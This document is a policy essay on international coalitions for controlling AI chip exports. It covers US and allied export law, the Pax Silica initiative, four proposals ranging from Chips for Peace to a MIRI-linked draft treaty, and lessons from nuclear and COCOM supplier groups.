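No group of governments has yet set up a supplier club for AI chips. Most controls on them come from US law, which also covers many chips made abroad. The Netherlands and Japan restrict some chipmaking machines under their own laws. Since December 2025, the US-led Pax Silica initiative has brought together many of the countries in the supply chain. Several writers have proposed more formal coalitions. Some of these could start without China, while others would need it as a founding member.

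### American law and the allies' own controls

The United States controls foreign-made chips through its foreign direct product rule, which covers a product if certain American technology or software went directly into it, or if the main equipment in the factory was made with such technology. Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC's factory uses American machines, so the finished chip falls under American export law. If the chip is powerful enough to need a licence for China, TSMC must get one from BIS.

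BIS has strong leverage because no advanced factory can run for long without American parts and software. It can also impose fines, and in 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying foreign-made drives to Huawei in breach of the rule. But a factory can only comply if it knows who its real customer is. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found that TSMC had made its main chip, apparently to fill an order from another Chinese company, Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei.

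The Netherlands and Japan concentrate their controls on chipmaking machines. In January 2023 they reached an understanding with the United States that the three governments never published. That September the Dutch government began to require licences for the more advanced of ASML's older, deep ultraviolet machines, and it has since added two more models and some measuring equipment. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. Neither country's rules name China. Taiwan, which controls far more of chip production than either country, put Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted buyers in 2025.

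These laws mostly cover goods exported from the country that passed them. A Dutch licence requirement can keep an ASML machine out of Shanghai, but it does not cover a chip that TSMC makes on such a machine. Only the United States claims authority over foreign-made goods in this way, and in December 2024 it used that claim to give other governments an incentive to adopt strict controls. BIS extended its rule to more foreign-made chipmaking machines but exempted about thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own. It did not exempt machines from South Korea or Taiwan. A government could thus keep control over its own exporters by writing rules that Washington found strict enough.

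The allied controls still leave gaps, especially for older machines and the servicing of machines already in China. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that the United States must persuade its partners to block China's access to the equipment that matters to its military ambitions.

### Pax Silica

Seven countries founded Pax Silica on 12 December 2025: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed, according to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. By late June 2026 it had 24 members, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), though another press report that week called the Netherlands the sixteenth member.

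The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, ranges from minerals and energy to data centres and AI models. It goes no further on export controls than "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies", so each government keeps its own control list and makes its own licensing decisions. It does not mention denial notices or a promise not to license a sale that another member has refused.

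Ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the first nine members and India. They agreed on common definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. According to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026), the text creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations. Of the five places that matter most to the supply of AI chips, the United States, Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, did not.

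In March the US State Department announced that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids for a cargo verification system, with up to $50 million available. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund the government had spent or whether anyone had won the cargo contract. A system that compares shipping records could help catch smugglers, but the pilot would begin in Panama, while the largest known diversion cases run through Southeast Asia.

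Membership does not guarantee access to chips either. When Pax Silica began, the consultancy BowerGroupAsia expected members to benefit from advanced chips and some relief from export controls (*US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*). But the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, BIS published its rule on remote access, which also requires a licence for many chip sales to Singapore. Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could be sure of trading with the other members.

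Pax Silica is therefore not a supplier club like the nuclear and chemical groups. Governments may use it to negotiate one, since its working group on technology security could draw up a common list. But Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, told IANS that he wants people to appreciate that "there's no ceiling to technology". The American government also presents AI as a source of growth rather than a technology to constrain, whereas the nuclear suppliers' group began by seeking to constrain its goods.

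### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition whose members would regulate the most capable AI models at home, share the benefits of safe AI with poorer states, and together deny outsiders the means to undercut these rules. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted all three commitments.

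Members would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and might extend the controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models. A central body would negotiate safety standards, and each state would write them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would review how well each state had done this. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to chips and models.

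The proposal uses the benefits to deal with the civilian market. A country could get subsidised access to models, reserved computing power, help adapting models to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe warns that if members hand over chips or weights, the recipient can leave the agreement and keep them. Rented computing and access to models are safer benefits because members can cut them off if the recipient leaves.

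Because chips have many harmless uses, he would test models instead of judging buyers, and a model without dangerous abilities would fall outside the agreement. This test would separate dangerous uses from harmless ones better than any property of the chip, but officials can apply it only inside member states, so the club would instead refuse chips to everyone else. The proposal does little about chips already sold, apart from hardware that might limit how a newly exported chip works, and it includes no procedure for updating the list.

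### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* links supply to inspection more tightly. An international agency would set safeguards for the training of leading models, and members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse large quantities of the best chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. This copies Article III of the NPT. The agreement needs only five suppliers to participate actively, and any state, including China, could qualify to buy.

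It would begin with a registry of chips. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one. Later, whoever last held a chip would be responsible if it went missing, and auditors would check the records at random. New chips would then carry features that restrict their use. For example, a chip might stop working unless it regularly received a signed permission, or a group of chips might be unable to start a large training run until several governments had approved it.

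Belfield addresses the civilian market by pointing to the small number of chips involved. The best AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. But Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in more than $100 billion a quarter, so even a limit on few chips affects a lot of revenue. Fast product cycles help the agreement because buyers must keep returning to the suppliers for newer chips.

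Two of its assumptions have become less plausible since 2024. Belfield thought smuggling was relatively small, but Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents. He also assumed that better results would continue to depend mainly on more compute, and wrote that the case for the agreement would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal. Algorithms have since improved that much, though developers with more compute still lead.

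### The Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, separates two problems that the other proposals treat together. The first is that terrorists and other rogue actors might obtain dangerous AI. To prevent this, the paper proposes treating AI chips much like enriched uranium, with a record of every high-end chip, licences that name the final recipient, notice of any resale, and inspectors who check that the chips are where they should be. Built-in software could stop a chip from working outside an approved location.

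The other problem is that a great power might try to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and gain control over its rivals. The strategy relies on deterrence to prevent this. A state that saw a rival making the attempt could sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by striking data centres, and the threat of sabotage should keep states from trying.

The plan therefore needs no common organisation. The United States and China could each guard their own chips because neither wants terrorists to have them. The plan also suits the large civilian market fairly well, since most buyers would face records and checks but would not be refused. But sales to rogue groups are a small part of the problem that American controls now address. A registry that works against terrorists would not settle how many chips ByteDance may buy. A group that needs only a published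 model and sixteen chips could also still escape notice.

### A treaty that covers existing chips

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, goes much further. The website accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so the draft would have all parties give up trying to build it. In return, they could keep making, buying and using AI chips under inspection, without fear that other states would act against them.

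The treaty would monitor production from memory and main processors to finished servers. Parties could sell chips and chipmaking machines to one another but not to outsiders. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that the rules are stricter for machines than for chips because a country might join, build a chip industry with the other parties' help, and then withdraw. North Korea used its NPT membership in a similar way before announcing its withdrawal in 2003.

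Of the four proposals, only *If Anyone Builds It* has a full plan for chips already sold. Its Article V would bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites. Owners of large data centres would leave their chips in place and admit inspectors. Owners of small clusters might have to move their machines to a bigger site and use them remotely.

The size limit follows from the limits on training. The treaty would put training runs above 10^22 operations under supervision and forbid those above 10^24, a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. The notes assume that 16 H100s run at half their peak 8-bit speed, so

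time to reach 10^24 operations = 10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

A cheat would need more chips, and detecting those is the hard part. According to the notes, sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and sites with 10,000 can probably be found, but it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 can. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could pass the forbidden level in a month. The treaty therefore depends on insider tips, sales records and short-notice inspections as well as satellites. Military data centres are a further problem. *Article VII*, from If Anyone Builds It, would allow special procedures for them, but concedes that other parties might find these unfair.

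MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a related draft, would let a technical body revise the thresholds as technology changes, and let the head of that body make emergency changes lasting up to thirty days. The United States and China would initially form the council above it, and each could veto a change. The draft also restricts research that would make training much cheaper or chips more efficient, and cites the 1946 American law that made nuclear weapons research secret from the moment it was created. No other proposal deals with better algorithms so directly. But only a few thousand physicists worked on the early bomb, mostly for governments, while AI researchers work in companies and universities around the world and can test many ideas on a handful of chips.

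| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Superintelligence Strategy | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bargain** | Safety rules in return for shared benefits and chips | Safeguards in return for chips | Each power guards its chips; rivals deter one another | No superintelligence; monitored chips stay lawful |
| **Members** | US and democratic allies first | Five suppliers; any compliant state can buy | No formal membership; needs Chinese restraint | Open to all; needs the US and China |
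| **Items** | Chips, equipment, perhaps cloud computing and weights | Best chips and the equipment to make them | High-end chips and model weights | Chips, chipmaking, large clusters and some research |
| **Civilian market** | Share benefits with members | Control very few chips | Track buyers, refuse few | Let monitored commercial use continue |
| **General-purpose use** | Test models for dangerous abilities | Inspect training, not the buyer's purpose | Screen out rogue buyers | Limit the size of training runs |
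| **Fast product cycles** | No set procedure | Buyers must keep coming back | No set procedure | A technical body revises the limits |
| **Chips already sold** | Little | Registry and audits | Records and inspections | Move them to declared sites |
| **Remote access** | Control large cloud sales | Report large cloud jobs | Little | Monitor rented chips; possibly ban outsiders |
| **Better algorithms and copies** | Protect weights | No answer | Protect weights; threaten sabotage | Restrict research |

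The proposals that cover more of the six differences depend more on China's cooperation. The allies could begin most of Chips for Peace without China. An agreement to register nearly every large cluster and restrict research would achieve little if China stayed out, since it can use millions of H100-equivalents and has some of the best researchers. Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the nuclear model altogether, would instead work through international standards bodies, which can include China because they withhold nothing from it.

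### A club against China or with it

The Soviet Union helped found the nuclear suppliers' group and signed the Montreal Protocol in the treaty's first year, in both cases for its own reasons. Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb at least as much as American leaders feared an Indian one, and ozone loss would expose Soviet citizens to more ultraviolet light too. The shared fear of new nuclear states led to cooperation in August 1977, when the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and pressure from several governments stopped the test. The Montreal negotiators made an allowance for factories that the Soviet Union was already building under its five-year plan.

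Pax Silica has a different purpose, which Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes as building a coalition that can compete with China on AI supply chains. China's government objects. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, repeats the foreign ministry's demand that nobody form exclusive blocs, and adds that such blocs raise costs and deprive other countries' companies of a big market. The newspaper has an obvious interest in making this argument, but several members of Pax Silica trade heavily with China and may find it persuasive.

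A government can belong to both kinds of club, as the United States did during the Cold War. From 1975 it belonged to the nuclear group alongside the Soviet Union while using COCOM to keep computers from the Soviets. The two memberships did not conflict, because the nuclear group controlled what its members sold to others and did not require them to sell to each other. The United States and China could similarly agree on rules for selling AI chips to third parties while the United States kept restricting sales to China.

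For now, the club against China has more leverage. Chinese factories cannot meet demand at home, so the suppliers can slow Chinese developers down, and Huawei has few chips to offer buyers elsewhere. Both advantages shrink as Chinese production grows. If Huawei could supply a data centre in any country that Nvidia had to refuse, a club without China would have little power over third parties. Such a club also gets no help from Chinese customs in stopping smuggling.

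A club that included China would fix those weaknesses, but it could not preserve an American lead over China and would give China influence over the rules. If the club decided by consensus, as the nuclear group does, China could block measures aimed at its partners.

Two summits in 2026 offer some evidence of a shared fear. After the first, in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for AI to stay under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always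 take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks includes this.

None of these announcements concerns chip sales, but they resemble the first steps on the path that MIRI sketches. That path begins with joint promises about the use of AI and secure lines between officials, and reaches verified limits on training only later. Under MIRI's proposal, both countries would also track their own chips from the start, but the summits produced no such commitment. Nuclear cooperation was also slow, as Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, opened the NPT for signature in 1968 and met in London as suppliers in 1975, after the Indian test. A similar delay for chips would probably outlast the present suppliers' advantage.

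This gives the United States a reason to bargain early, while it still has chips that China cannot make. Belfield sees his agreement as a way to do that, because it would let China earn access that American controls deny. But China's restrictions on H200 imports suggest that it may not concede much to get chips. It might be more interested in a promise that concerns its own safety, such as warning of a dangerous AI incident or keeping advanced models from terrorists.

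### Exceptions for the leading member

Critics complain that Washington asks its allies to restrict exports while making exceptions for itself. A week after the launch of Pax Silica, Helberg defended chip sales to China, saying the administration had "struck the right balance", according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. In the following months BIS approved the sale of several hundred thousand AI chips to Chinese companies, subject to a US tariff, while American officials and members of Congress urged the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of more chipmaking machines.

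ASML also has much more to lose in China than Nvidia does. China accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025, while licensed sales to China recently brought in only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up more of its business when an American company gets licences.

The complaint is fairer about procedure than about substance. ASML's large Chinese sales consist of older machines, and the H200 is an older chip, so both governments allow sales of second-best products and withhold the best. But they never agreed on which products to withhold, and the United States could relax its own limits without anyone's consent.

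The same quarrel damaged COCOM. In 1981 the Reagan administration lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union, and the next year it tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. It applied American law to European firms that used American technology, much as the foreign direct product rule does now. The British, French, West German and Italian governments objected, and some ordered their companies to fulfil the contracts. The administration dropped the measures within five months.

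The United States also led the push for the nuclear group's 2008 exemption for India, but the other members had to agree to it. The Bush administration wanted closer relations with India and business for American reactor makers. The members failed to agree in August. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until a second meeting in September, and gave way after heavy American pressure and a renewed Indian promise not to test nuclear weapons.

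Even so, the exemption weakened the group's authority somewhat. The group had insisted on full-scope safeguards for sixteen years, and then let a state with nuclear weapons buy reactors without them. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and American objections were less persuasive when China went ahead with two more reactors in Pakistan. The exemption also brought American companies less business than its American supporters had hoped. France signed a nuclear agreement with India before the United States did, Russia kept building reactors in India, and American companies had not completed one there by 2025.

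An exception thus weakens a supplier group even when every member approves it. The nuclear group survived this one, though, and its members could at least demand something in return. America's partners had no such chance with the H200. This is partly why O'Keefe wants a formal agreement among the chip suppliers, with procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". If members had to consult before approving a sale that a partner had refused, as they do in the nuclear group, the rule would have to bind the United States too, and Washington would be less free to change its own policy.
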